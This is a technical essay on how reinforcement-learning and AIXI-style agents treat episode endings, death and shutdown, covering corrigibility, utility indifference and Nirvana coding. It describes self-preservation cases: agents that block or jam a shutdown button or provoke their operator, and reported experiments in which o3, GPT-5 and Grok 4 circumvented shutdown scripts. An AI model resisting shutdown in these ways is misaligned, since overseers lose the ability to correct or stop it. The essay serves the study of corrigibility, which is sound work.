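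When a time limit ends an episode, the reward $d$ in the earlier formula for an absorbing state should be whatever the agent would have earned by continuing. The mistake is to set $d$ to 0. Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward. Although they trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

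Other tasks do last for a fixed time. The ending is then part of the environment, and nothing after it should count, but the agent needs to know how much time remains. In the "Last Moment" problem from "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning", the agent can stay put for no reward or jump, which earns 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump on the final step. An agent without a clock can't tell that step from any other, so its best option is never to jump.

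If an agent doesn't know how much time remains, the risk of the episode ending also appears to depend on its policy. If it spends all of a 100-step episode in its starting state, the episode appears to end on 1% of its steps there, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never appears to end there. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain some distance. This policy is good if the task ends with the episode, but bad if the robot has to keep going.

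The experiments ran on OpenAI Gym. Its widely used successor, Gymnasium, now makes the distinction explicit by reporting "terminated" and "truncated" as separate signals.

### Death as missing probability

A simulator can signal to the learner that the robot has fallen over. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies agents whose beliefs may contain no such signal, mainly *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent. AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives more prior weight to those with shorter descriptions. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture.

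AIXI has to use semimeasures because no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish (the halting problem). Some programs produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No procedure can identify and remove all of them, so AIXI's mixture includes them, and its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1.

This shortfall is the measure loss that Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret as the probability of death. In an environment $\mu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, it is

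$$L_\mu(h,a)=1-\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid h,a)$$

The definition fits the ordinary meaning of death quite well. A policy gives an action for every history that ends in an observation, so if no observation arrives, the policy selects no further action and the interaction stops.

To compare this definition with the absorbing death-state, they build a second environment $\mu'$ in three steps:

1. Add a "death" observation with reward 0.
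2. After each history and action, give this observation the probability that was missing from $\mu$, and leave all other probabilities as they were.
3. Once it has occurred, make it occur at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ now add up to 1. Theorem 5 states that every policy $\pi$ has the same value in both environments. To prove it, divide the possible histories up to step $n$ into those where the agent is still alive and those where it has died. Writing $r_n(h)$ for the last reward in history $h$,

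$$V_{\mu'}(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\Big[\sum_{h\ \text{alive}} r_n(h)\,\mu'(h)+\sum_{h\ \text{dead}} 0\cdot\mu'(h)\Big]$$

where $\mu'(h)$ is the probability of $h$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The second sum is 0. A history in which the agent is alive contains no death observation, so it has the same probability under $\mu'$ as under $\mu$. Replacing $\mu'(h)$ with $\mu(h)$ in the first sum gives $V_\mu(\pi)$, which completes the proof.

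In the earlier case, one observation has probability 0.6, another has 0.3, and 0.1 is missing. If the first leads to a total of 0.8 and the second to 0.5, the value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63. Including a death-state adds 0.1 × 0, so the value is still 0.63.

The theorem implies that an agent can account for its own death without explicitly representing it, because the missing probability already lowers the value of dangerous actions. It also implies that the agent treats death as if it had a reward of 0, although neither the designer nor the agent specified that value.

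### Why adding a constant changes the choice

Normally a designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing what the agent does. If all histories are infinite, adding $c$ to each reward adds $c$ to the value of every policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that this works only if the environment is a proper measure, with no missing probability.

If probability can go missing, the agent collects the extra $c$ only while it is alive. Let $s_n(\pi)$ be the probability that the observation at step $n$ arrives under policy $\pi$. The new value is

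$$V_c(\pi)=V(\pi)+c\,\Lambda(\pi),\qquad \Lambda(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n s_n(\pi)$$

The quantity $\Lambda$ is the policy's *expected discounted lifetime*. It is 1 for a policy that never risks death and 0 for one that causes death before the first observation. A policy with a larger $\Lambda$ therefore gains more from a positive $c$ and loses more from a negative one.

Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ has three options. A safe job gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. A risky job gives 0.8 per step, but the agent has a 1% chance of dying after each step. The last option is immediate death. The risky job's discounted lifetime is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.50.

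| Option | Discounted lifetime | Original rewards | After subtracting 0.3 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 1 | **0.50** | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Risky job | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.25** | −0.10 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With the original rewards, the agent takes the safe job. After the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, the safe job gives a reward of −0.5 per step and the agent chooses to die. The world has not changed, and the risky job still gives 0.3 more per step than the safe one.

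For AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment, certain death is worth 0 because no further reward arrives. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value other than 0, that value must be above 0, so the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If every action had a value of 0, they would all be tied. If all rewards are negative, any action that might be followed by another observation has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

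The column for subtracting 0.3 shows behavior that neither theorem covers. All the rewards are still positive, so the agent avoids certain death, as Theorem 7 requires, but it now accepts a 1% risk of death at every step for higher rewards. It switches from the safe job to the risky one once the designer has subtracted about 0.2. The sign of the rewards determines whether the agent avoids certain death, but its willingness to take smaller risks changes gradually with $c$.

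AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so its choices also depend on how probable it thinks death is, an estimate that changes with experience.

One can also describe the shift as a change in the worth of death. If the rewards stay as they are but the death-state has a reward of $d$, a policy is worth $V(\pi)+d\,(1-\Lambda(\pi))$. Rearranging the formula for $V_c$ gives

$$V(\pi)+c\,\Lambda(\pi)=\big[V(\pi)-c\,(1-\Lambda(\pi))\big]+c$$

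The final $c$ is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses. Adding $c$ to every reward therefore has the same effect as leaving the rewards unchanged and setting death's reward to $-c$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from each makes death worth as much as receiving the highest possible reward forever. The finite version of Nirvana is worth the same, but an agent that maximises expected reward in a known environment has no Murphy to keep it from that reward, so it tries to die.

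A designer can avoid the effect by including the death-state explicitly in the environment and adding $c$ to its reward along with all the others. Every policy then gains exactly $c$, so the designer can again shift rewards freely, but still has to choose the death-state's original reward.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter call their result surprising, and for AIXI it is, because nobody chose the zero deliberately. In tasks with explicit endings, designers use the same effect on purpose. In a shortest-path problem, every step has a negative reward and the destination has a reward of zero, so the agent tries to finish quickly, as in Theorem 8. Some of the simulated robots that Pardo and colleagues trained receive a bonus for every step they stay upright, which is a positive $c$. This bonus can be too strong an incentive. Without discounting or a clock, one agent learned to stand still and collect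 it.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter conclude that changing the range of rewards changes how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself, and they suggest that this might help with shutting such an agent down.

### Do rewards collected before death count?

So far, an agent that earns something and then dies has kept what it earned. That isn't how Hutter originally defined AIXI for an infinite future. Leike and Hutter compare two formulas that look interchangeable:

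$$\begin{aligned}
\text{iterative:}\quad & (1-\gamma)\lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{h\ \text{of length } m}\mu(h)\sum_{n=0}^{m-1}\gamma^n r_n(h)\\
\text{recursive:}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\sum_{h\ \text{of length } n+1}\mu(h)\,r_n(h)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r_n(h)$ is the reward at step $n$ of history $h$. The recursive formula counts each reward as it arrives. The iterative formula adds up the rewards of whole histories of length $m$ and then lets $m$ grow, so it eventually omits all the rewards from any history that ends early. If no probability is missing, every history goes on forever and the two formulas agree.

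In Leike and Hutter's example, one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another earns a tiny reward, say 0.01, followed by zeros forever. An agent using the recursive formula chooses the first action. Under the iterative formula, which Leike and Hutter say "conditions on surviving forever", the first action is worth nothing, so the agent chooses the second.

It affects the risky job even more. The chance of surviving $m$ steps is about $0.99^m$, which shrinks to 0 as $m$ grows, so the job is worth 0 no matter how much money the agent makes or loses at each step.

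Theorem 5 therefore depends on the recursive formula. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Adding a death-state turns this into an infinite history, with a reward of 1 followed by zeros. The iterative formula counts the 1 when the death-state is present but leaves it out when the probability is missing, so under that formula the two definitions of death are no longer equivalent. The loss-based version of Nirvana treats missing probability as the iterative formula does, since a contradiction also removes the losses from earlier steps.

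Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive formula because it makes a nearly optimal agent easier to compute, and they decline to argue about whether an environment can really end. Under the recursive formula, for any margin of error, an ordinary program can approximate a policy within that margin of the best one by revising its answer as it runs, although it can't determine when its answer is final. They show that under the iterative formula, some versions of AIXI with an infinite future have no such policy once the margin is small enough.

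## What does an agent come to believe about its own end?

The agents that sought or avoided death in the previous examples mostly knew how likely each action was to kill them. AIXI has to estimate this from experience. Because an agent receives no observation after it dies, everything AIXI learns about the risk comes from steps it survived.

### Survival as evidence of safety

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls an environment *safe* if the probabilities of the possible next observations always sum to 1, and *risky* otherwise. A risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the observations keep their relative probabilities but the agent never dies. The twin divides each observation's probability by the sum of those probabilities, after every history and action. If $\mu$ gives the only two possible observations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3,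 the twin gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

Suppose an agent gives some prior weight to both. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability it gave to the observation that arrived. The twin always gave that observation at least as much probability as $\mu$ did, so after each step the ratio of the two weights becomes

$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}\;\longmapsto\;\big(1-L_\mu(h,a)\big)\,\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}$$

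where $L_\mu(h,a)$ is the measure loss, here read as the chance of dying at that step. The multiplier is never above 1, so the ratio can never rise. This is Theorem 10 of Martin, Everitt and Hutter.

The table follows an agent that starts with equal weight on "safe" and on "10% risk of death per step".

| Steps survived | Odds of risky against safe | Probability of risky | Estimated risk at the next step |
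|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

If the environment is in fact the risky one, the true figure in the last column is 10% in every row.

The agent's reasoning is correct. If 1,000 such agents start in each environment, about 122 of the risky group and all 1,000 of the safe group are alive after 20 steps. A randomly chosen survivor is in the risky environment with probability 122/1,122, or 0.11, which matches the agent's belief. Martin, Everitt and Hutter explain the drift as an observation selection effect, since only living agents have beliefs. At the first step, the agent has a 5% chance of dying, which would prove the environment risky, and a 95% chance of surviving, which lowers the probability of "risky" to about 0.474. The average over both outcomes is still 0.5, but an agent that dies cannot hold the belief that its environment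 is certainly risky.

Warning signs don't help an agent tell $\mu$ from its twin, because an alarm that sounds before dangerous steps in $\mu$ also sounds in the twin, where it is always false. Surviving a step with a 50% risk halves the agent's odds for $\mu$, while surviving one with a 1% risk barely changes them, so the agent believes it is safer the more danger it has survived.

The safe and risky jobs from earlier show how this can change a decision. The safe job is worth 0.5, and the risky one is worth 0.40 if its 1% risk of death per step is real or 0.80 if it is harmless. An agent that gives "harmless" a weight of 20% values the risky job at 0.48, so it takes the safe one. Suppose its designer makes it do the risky job for a while. If it is still alive after 27 steps, its weight on "harmless" has risen to almost 25%. It then values the risky job at slightly more than 0.5 and chooses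 to stay, whereas an agent that knew the risk was real would leave.

### The long run and the role of the prior

If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death approaches zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 9). The estimate therefore approaches the truth, as one would hope.

Theorem 11 reaches the same conclusion for a computable environment that is risky. Write $\xi$ for AIXI's weighted mixture of all its hypotheses. The proof shows that its predictions approach those of the safe twin:

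$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\mu_{\text{norm}}(o_t\mid\cdot)-\xi(o_t\mid\cdot)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$$

Here $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the twin. If that program has 1,000 bits, the infinite sum is at most 693. Each step on which the two predictions differ by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01, so on average there are at most about 69,300 such steps. The differences must shrink to zero, and because no probability is missing from the twin's predictions, the amount missing from $\xi$ must shrink to zero too.

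The theorem describes a limit that many agents will die before approaching. At a constant risk of 10% per step, only 0.5% of agents survive 50 steps and the chance of surviving forever is zero, so the finite figures in the table are more informative than the limit. If the danger fades with time, an agent may survive forever, but then the odds for $\mu$ needn't fall to zero. These odds equal the initial odds multiplied by the chance of having survived the risks so far. If the risks add up to a 30% chance of dying over an endless life, the odds never fall below 70% of their starting value. The agent's estimate of the risk still approaches zero because the true risk does.

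Of the three theorems, only Theorem 11 depends on AIXI's prior, the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Theorems 9 and 10 hold for any Bayesian agent with a countable class of hypotheses, provided each hypothesis has positive weight and the class includes the true environment. Theorem 10 also requires the class to include the safe twin. Martin, Everitt and Hutter consider this a mild requirement for AIXI because its class is so large.

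An agent with a different prior may still stop expecting to die, as the one in the table does. But if its only hypotheses are a 10% and a 20% risk of death per step, surviving is evidence for the lower figure, so its estimate settles at 10%, not zero. The prior also affects how long the change takes. If the twin's shortest program is 10 bits longer than that of $\mu$, the Solomonoff prior starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of $\mu$. At a 10% risk of death per step, the agent needs to survive 66 steps before it considers the twin more likely.

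### Dangers the agent never tests

All these conclusions apply only to actions the agent takes. Martin, Everitt and Hutter illustrate this limit with a cliff. At every step the agent can stay put, which is safe, or jump, which is certain to kill it. An agent that believes this never jumps. A second environment is identical except that jumping is harmless. Both environments assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it stays put, so the ratio of their weights never changes. An agent that starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after a million steps of staying put.

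AIXI therefore "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The belief about the cliff protects the agent from a real danger, but it would last just as long if it were false. Suppose staying put earns 0.5 per step and a harmless jump leads to 0.9 per step. If the agent gives equal weight to the jump being harmless and being fatal, it values jumping at 0.45, so it stays at the edge forever and never discovers whether it is missing the higher reward.

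An agent could correct such errors by exploring more, but exploring would expose it to real dangers. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value still available from its current position. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything, because an option it has stopped testing might have become better than its current one. It therefore never gives up jumping permanently, and if each jump has a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%.

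Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose all access to it. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act. Both outcomes are consistent with the definition of optimality, because an agent in an inescapable trap is already doing as well as any agent could from there.

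The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring, because nothing untried could be much better. Finite Nirvana would be a heaven of this kind if an agent could really reach it. Cohen and colleagues note that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption. They propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help, but it isn't guaranteed to find anything better.

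### Missing probability as ignorance

The arithmetic behind Theorem 10 does not require missing probability to mean death. If two weather forecasters always agree on the proportions between sun, rain and snow, but one gives probabilities that add up to 1 and the other gives probabilities that add up to 0.9, the second loses 10% of their credibility relative to the first each day, whatever the weather. The loss occurs because the second forecaster leaves 10% of the probability unassigned, even though nobody has escaped any danger.

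Missing probability may not correspond to death. A robot's body might be crushed while its data feed continues with black images and zero reward, in which case no probability need be missing. Probability could also be missing without the agent dying, because one of AIXI's hypotheses may be a program that gets stuck in a loop at a point unrelated to the agent's body.

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* works out what follows if the gap represents ignorance. It replaces the semimeasure with its *core*, the credal set of all complete probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These distributions can put the missing probability on any continuation of the history where it went missing.

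To evaluate a policy, they use the *Choquet integral*, which extends the ordinary expectation to probabilities that don't add up. For a total reward $U$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint U\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(U\ge b)\,db$$

The formula calculates the probability that the total is *guaranteed* to reach each threshold $b$, then takes the area under the resulting curve. Missing probability counts towards a threshold only if every possible continuation would reach it. When no probability is missing, the formula gives the usual expected value.

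Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy has a 0.7 probability of a total of 0.5, with the other 0.3 missing from the start. The guaranteed probability of reaching a threshold is 0.7 for thresholds above 0 and up to 0.5, and zero beyond that. The Choquet integral is the area under this curve, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Letting Murphy place the missing 0.3 on a total of 0 gives an expected value of 0.35 too. The two calculations agree for any bounded total because the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value over the core, so an agent that maximises the integral is using maximin.

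If totals can be negative, the formula needs a second term, $\int_{-\infty}^0[\nu(U\ge b)-1]\,db$. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the total of 0.5 to −0.5 and makes the worst possible total −1. The first term is then zero. In the second term, thresholds between −1 and −0.5 contribute 0.5 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.15, and thresholds between −0.5 and 0 contribute 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5, so the result is −0.65.

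The table compares this with other ways to assign the missing 0.3. *Normalisation* spreads it over the predicted outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, as in the safe twin.

| What fills the missing 0.3 | Original rewards | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| The worst continuation | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| The best continuation | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Normalisation | 0.50 | −0.50 |

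On the original scale, death and worst-case ignorance have the same value. Shifting the rewards down makes them differ, because death stays at 0 while the value of the worst continuation falls. Suppose the agent can choose between the gamble and a sure total of 0.4, which becomes −0.6 after the shift. An agent that interprets the gap as death takes the sure total before the shift and the gamble after it. Agents with the other three interpretations make the same choice both times.

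When probabilities sum to less than 1, the loss-based version of Nirvana treats the missing probability as a contradiction and fills it with the best continuation. Wyeth and Hutter's version treats it as something unknown and lets Murphy, the adversary in maximin, choose the continuation. Both agents use maximin, but the first values the policy at 0.65 and the second at 0.35. A theory that includes both ignorance and contradictions therefore can't represent both as a plain shortfall from 1.

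### When ignorance and death give the same value

Wyeth and Hutter show that the agreement in the first column holds generally. If there are finitely many possible rewards, including 0 and none negative, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value, which counts each reward as it arrives. The worst continuation of an interrupted history is then zero reward forever. This adds nothing to the rewards already collected, and neither does treating the history as finished.

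The condition that 0 must be a possible reward matters even when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between action 1, which pays 1, and action 2, which pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The weights on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the ending is death, always choosing action 2 is worth

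$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent plays safe. If the ending is only a gap in what the agent can predict, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, because the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 then guarantees 1 per step plus an extra 1 whenever the prediction holds, for a total of 1 + ⅓ = 4/3. The worst-case reasoner takes the perilous action, and it would be right to do so if 1 really were the lowest possible reward.

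The pessimistic value also equals an ordinary average in which each interrupted history has the value of its worst continuation. An agent that has observed part of a history can therefore ignore the branches that didn't occur. The infra-Bayesian update had to store the value of those branches because, in general, Murphy's choice of environment links one branch to another.

This scheme doesn't fit every way of valuing death. A theorist who takes death literally might assign high utility to an agent dying after it completes a task. If the utility of a finished history differs from that of its worst continuation, no Choquet integral over infinite histories reproduces the agent's values in general.

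### Why pessimism is easier to compute

No program can calculate AIXI's probabilities exactly, but by running more hypotheses for longer, a program can produce estimates that only rise towards the true values. Quantities that a program can approximate this way are called *lower semicomputable*. Wyeth and Hutter show that the pessimistic value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities of histories under the policy are lower semicomputable too. The value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the environment is.

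The example with the missing 0.3 shows why. Partway through the calculation, a program may have found only 0.5 of the 0.7 probability. With the original rewards, its estimate is 0.25, which later rises to 0.35. After the shift, the pessimistic estimate rises from 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75 to −0.65. The estimate can't fall, because newly found probability moves from the worst possible outcome to one that is at least as good.

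Under the death reading, the shifted estimate instead falls from −0.25 to −0.35, because newly found probability moves from death, which has value 0, to an outcome with negative value. The early estimates are too high, and in general no program can avoid this by starting with a lower estimate and raising it.

The stronger property has a small practical benefit. It doesn't improve Leike and Hutter's result for their nearly optimal version of AIXI, because that version needs only estimates that eventually converge, from either direction. But it can help prove that AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, approaches the ideal as those limits rise.

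### Does ignorance call for pessimism?

An agent can accept that missing probability represents ignorance without assuming the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that the credal-set reading doesn't itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post that accompanies the paper, Wyeth calls the connection to computability one line of evidence that pessimism is natural, and says its implications need further study. The post also describes the work as an early conference paper that lacks complete proofs and is much shallower than infra-Bayesianism.

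Ease of computation seems a weak reason to adopt an attitude to risk. A better reason for moderate pessimism is that an agent can't steer towards good outcomes in parts of the world it can't predict, so things will probably go worse there than in parts it can predict. But that supports expecting a mediocre continuation, not the worst possible one.

The choice matters more when more probability is missing. If the gap in the example shrank from 0.3 to 0.003, no two rows of the table would differ by more than 0.003. Theorem 11 implies that the gap at each step shrinks like this along the path AIXI follows, whether the gap stands for death or ignorance. For actions the agent has never tried, the gap can stay just as large. At the cliff, all the probability is missing after a jump. With rewards between 0 and 1, both death and worst-case ignorance make jumping worth 0, and the agent stays put.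 If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying put is worth −0.5, death is still worth 0, and the worst continuation is worth −1. The agent that expects death now jumps, while the agent that expects the worst continuation stays.

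## What happens when the ending is a shutdown the agent can influence?

At the cliff, only the agent's choice matters, but a shutdown usually also involves an operator who decides whether to press a button. The agent may be able to prevent the press or cause it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its agent three options: defer to the human, block the shutdown or cause it.

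### When interfering is worth the cost

Let $V$ be the value the agent expects if it continues, $s$ the value it assigns to shutdown, and $k$ the cost of interfering with the button in either direction. If the operator is about to press, leaving the button alone is worth $s$ and blocking it is worth $V-k$. If the operator isn't about to press, leaving the button alone is worth $V$ and causing a shutdown is worth $s-k$. The agent therefore

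$$\begin{cases}\text{blocks shutdown} & \text{if } V-s>k\\ \text{causes shutdown} & \text{if } s-V>k\\ \text{leaves the button alone} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table uses $s=0.5$ and $k=0.05$.

| Value of continuing, *V* | *V* − *s* | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.20 | Causes shutdown |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | Leaves the button alone |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | Blocks shutdown |

A designer could fix the first row by lowering $s$ to 0.3, but the agent would then block shutdown in the other two rows. The agent leaves the button alone only if $V$ is within $k$ of $s$, so no single $s$ works for two situations whose values of $V$ differ by more than $2k$. If interfering changes the probability of shutdown by only $\delta$, the agent compares $\delta(V-s)$ with $k$. With $\delta=0.1$, even the agent in the last row would leave the button alone, because it would gain only 0.03 by interfering,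 which is less than $k=0.05$.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a similar result for an agent that receives a fixed payoff for shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed. If the payoff is too low, the agent uses resources to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent uses resources to cause one. In their simplest example, they set the payoff equal to the most the agent could obtain if nobody pressed the button. But if the agent later wins the lottery, continuing becomes worth more than the payoff, and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. They also note that the payoff must be more exact when interfering takes few resources.

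*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which $k$ is effectively zero. Thornley assumes that the agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button but not about the tampering itself. Given some standard assumptions about rational choice, such an agent blocks shutdown whenever it even slightly prefers what it expects if the button is not pressed to what it expects if the button is pressed.

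Thorstad objects that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so it can lower $V$. Suppose the agent in the last row takes a request to mean that continuing has a 40% chance of being worth 0. Then $V$ falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the agent leaves the button alone. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to defying a request, which raises $k$.

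This reply depends on the agent's goals being roughly right. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews show that how often models avoid shutdown depends heavily on their instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok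 4's rate to 2%. As Thorstad points out, continuing to solve maths problems harms nobody, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models would respond to shutdown requests made to prevent a catastrophe.

### Shutdown coded as Nirvana

A theorist might try to avoid choosing $s$ by treating shutdown as Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel did not propose this use, but the derivation below starts from their definitions, with infinite reward for Nirvana and maximin choice.

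Suppose first that the agent's set of environments includes one where nobody ever presses the shutdown button and one where the operator presses it at the start. The agent can keep working, make a backup first, or jam the button.

| Policy | Nobody presses | Operator presses | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.80 | ∞ | **0.80** |
| Make a backup, then work | 0.78 | ∞ | 0.78 |
| Jam the button, then work | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

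Murphy avoids the environment that leads to shutdown, so the agent values working as if shutdown could not occur. It has no reason to accept a lower value to jam the button, which is what a designer would want. It also has no reason to make a backup, although one would be useful if the operator did press the button. If shutdown instead had an ordinary value, say 0.2 without a backup and 0.6 with one, those would be the lowest values for working, compared with 0.75 for jamming the button, so the agent would jam it.

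The agent leaves the button alone only because jamming it would reduce its reward. If it could reuse the button's parts and earn 0.81 in both environments, it would jam the button for the extra 0.01.

In the second case, the agent has a policy that might lead to shutdown in every environment. The agent can provoke the operator, who is attentive in one environment and usually asleep in the other.

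| Policy | Attentive operator | Sleepy operator | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Provoke the operator | ∞ (90% chance of shutdown) | ∞ (1% chance of shutdown) | **∞** |

Murphy has no environment that gives the second policy a finite value, so the agent provokes the operator. The set of environments violates Nirvana-free nonemptiness, which requires every policy to avoid Nirvana in at least one environment. A theorist could repair it by adding an environment where the button is broken. If provoking the operator is worth 0.5 there and working is worth 0.6, the agent works normally. But it does so only because its beliefs allow for a broken button, even though the designer may know the button works.

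If every environment has even a 1% chance of shutdown no matter what the agent does, every policy has infinite value and the agent can't choose between them. This is a serious problem for this coding because few real operators would rule out ever switching a machine off.

An agent can also use shutdown to escape its worst case. Suppose work earns 0.8 in a rich environment and 0.3 in a poor one, and the agent can reach the button only in the poor one. A cautious policy earns 0.5 in both. If the agent plans to work in the rich environment and press the button in the poor one, its worst-case value is 0.8, because Murphy can't use the poor environment. The agent prefers this plan to the cautious policy, even though the plan ends in a real shutdown if the environment is poor.

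Coding shutdown as the finite version of Nirvana means setting $s=1$ in the inequality. If the agent can press the button itself at the start, it does so whenever $1-V$ is greater than $k$. Provoking the operator becomes less attractive. If provoking yields 0.5 when no shutdown follows, its value is 0.95 with the attentive operator but only 0.505 with the sleepy one. The lower value is less than the 0.6 the agent gets from working normally, so it works normally.

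### Utility indifference

A designer can adjust $s$ to match $V$ instead of choosing one value in advance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. The threat gives the AI a reason to seize control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing that reason by making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

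Soares and colleagues work this out for an agent that acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let $U_N$ be its utility function for normal operation and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. After a press, the agent maximises $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

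If continuing is worth 0.8 and shutting down is worth 0.1, the correction added to the value of shutting down is 0.7. If good news raises the value of continuing to 0.95, the correction rises to 0.85. With the correction included, continuing and shutting down always have the same expected value, so the agent won't give up any utility merely to change the probability that someone presses the shutdown button. Once someone presses it, the correction is already fixed, so the agent can increase its utility only by shutting down properly.

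Before it observes the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody will press it. This matches the first Nirvana case, but it leaves the agent unprepared for a shutdown. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey a shutdown signal would lower its utility by 0.001 in normal operation. Leaving the feature out would lower the value of a shutdown under $U_S$ by 0.9. The agent still leaves it out, because the correction makes up for the full 0.9 and adds the 0.001 gained by omitting the feature. It is just as careless with any new AI system it builds. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement, which this agent doesn't meet.

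The agent may also cause shutdowns to "manage the news". In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so continuing is worth 10 given no press. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. The Nirvana agent that planned to press the button in the poor environment made a similar calculation.

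Soares and colleagues suggest that the second problem might be solved by asking what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, instead of conditioning on it not being pressed. They consider the first problem harder, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

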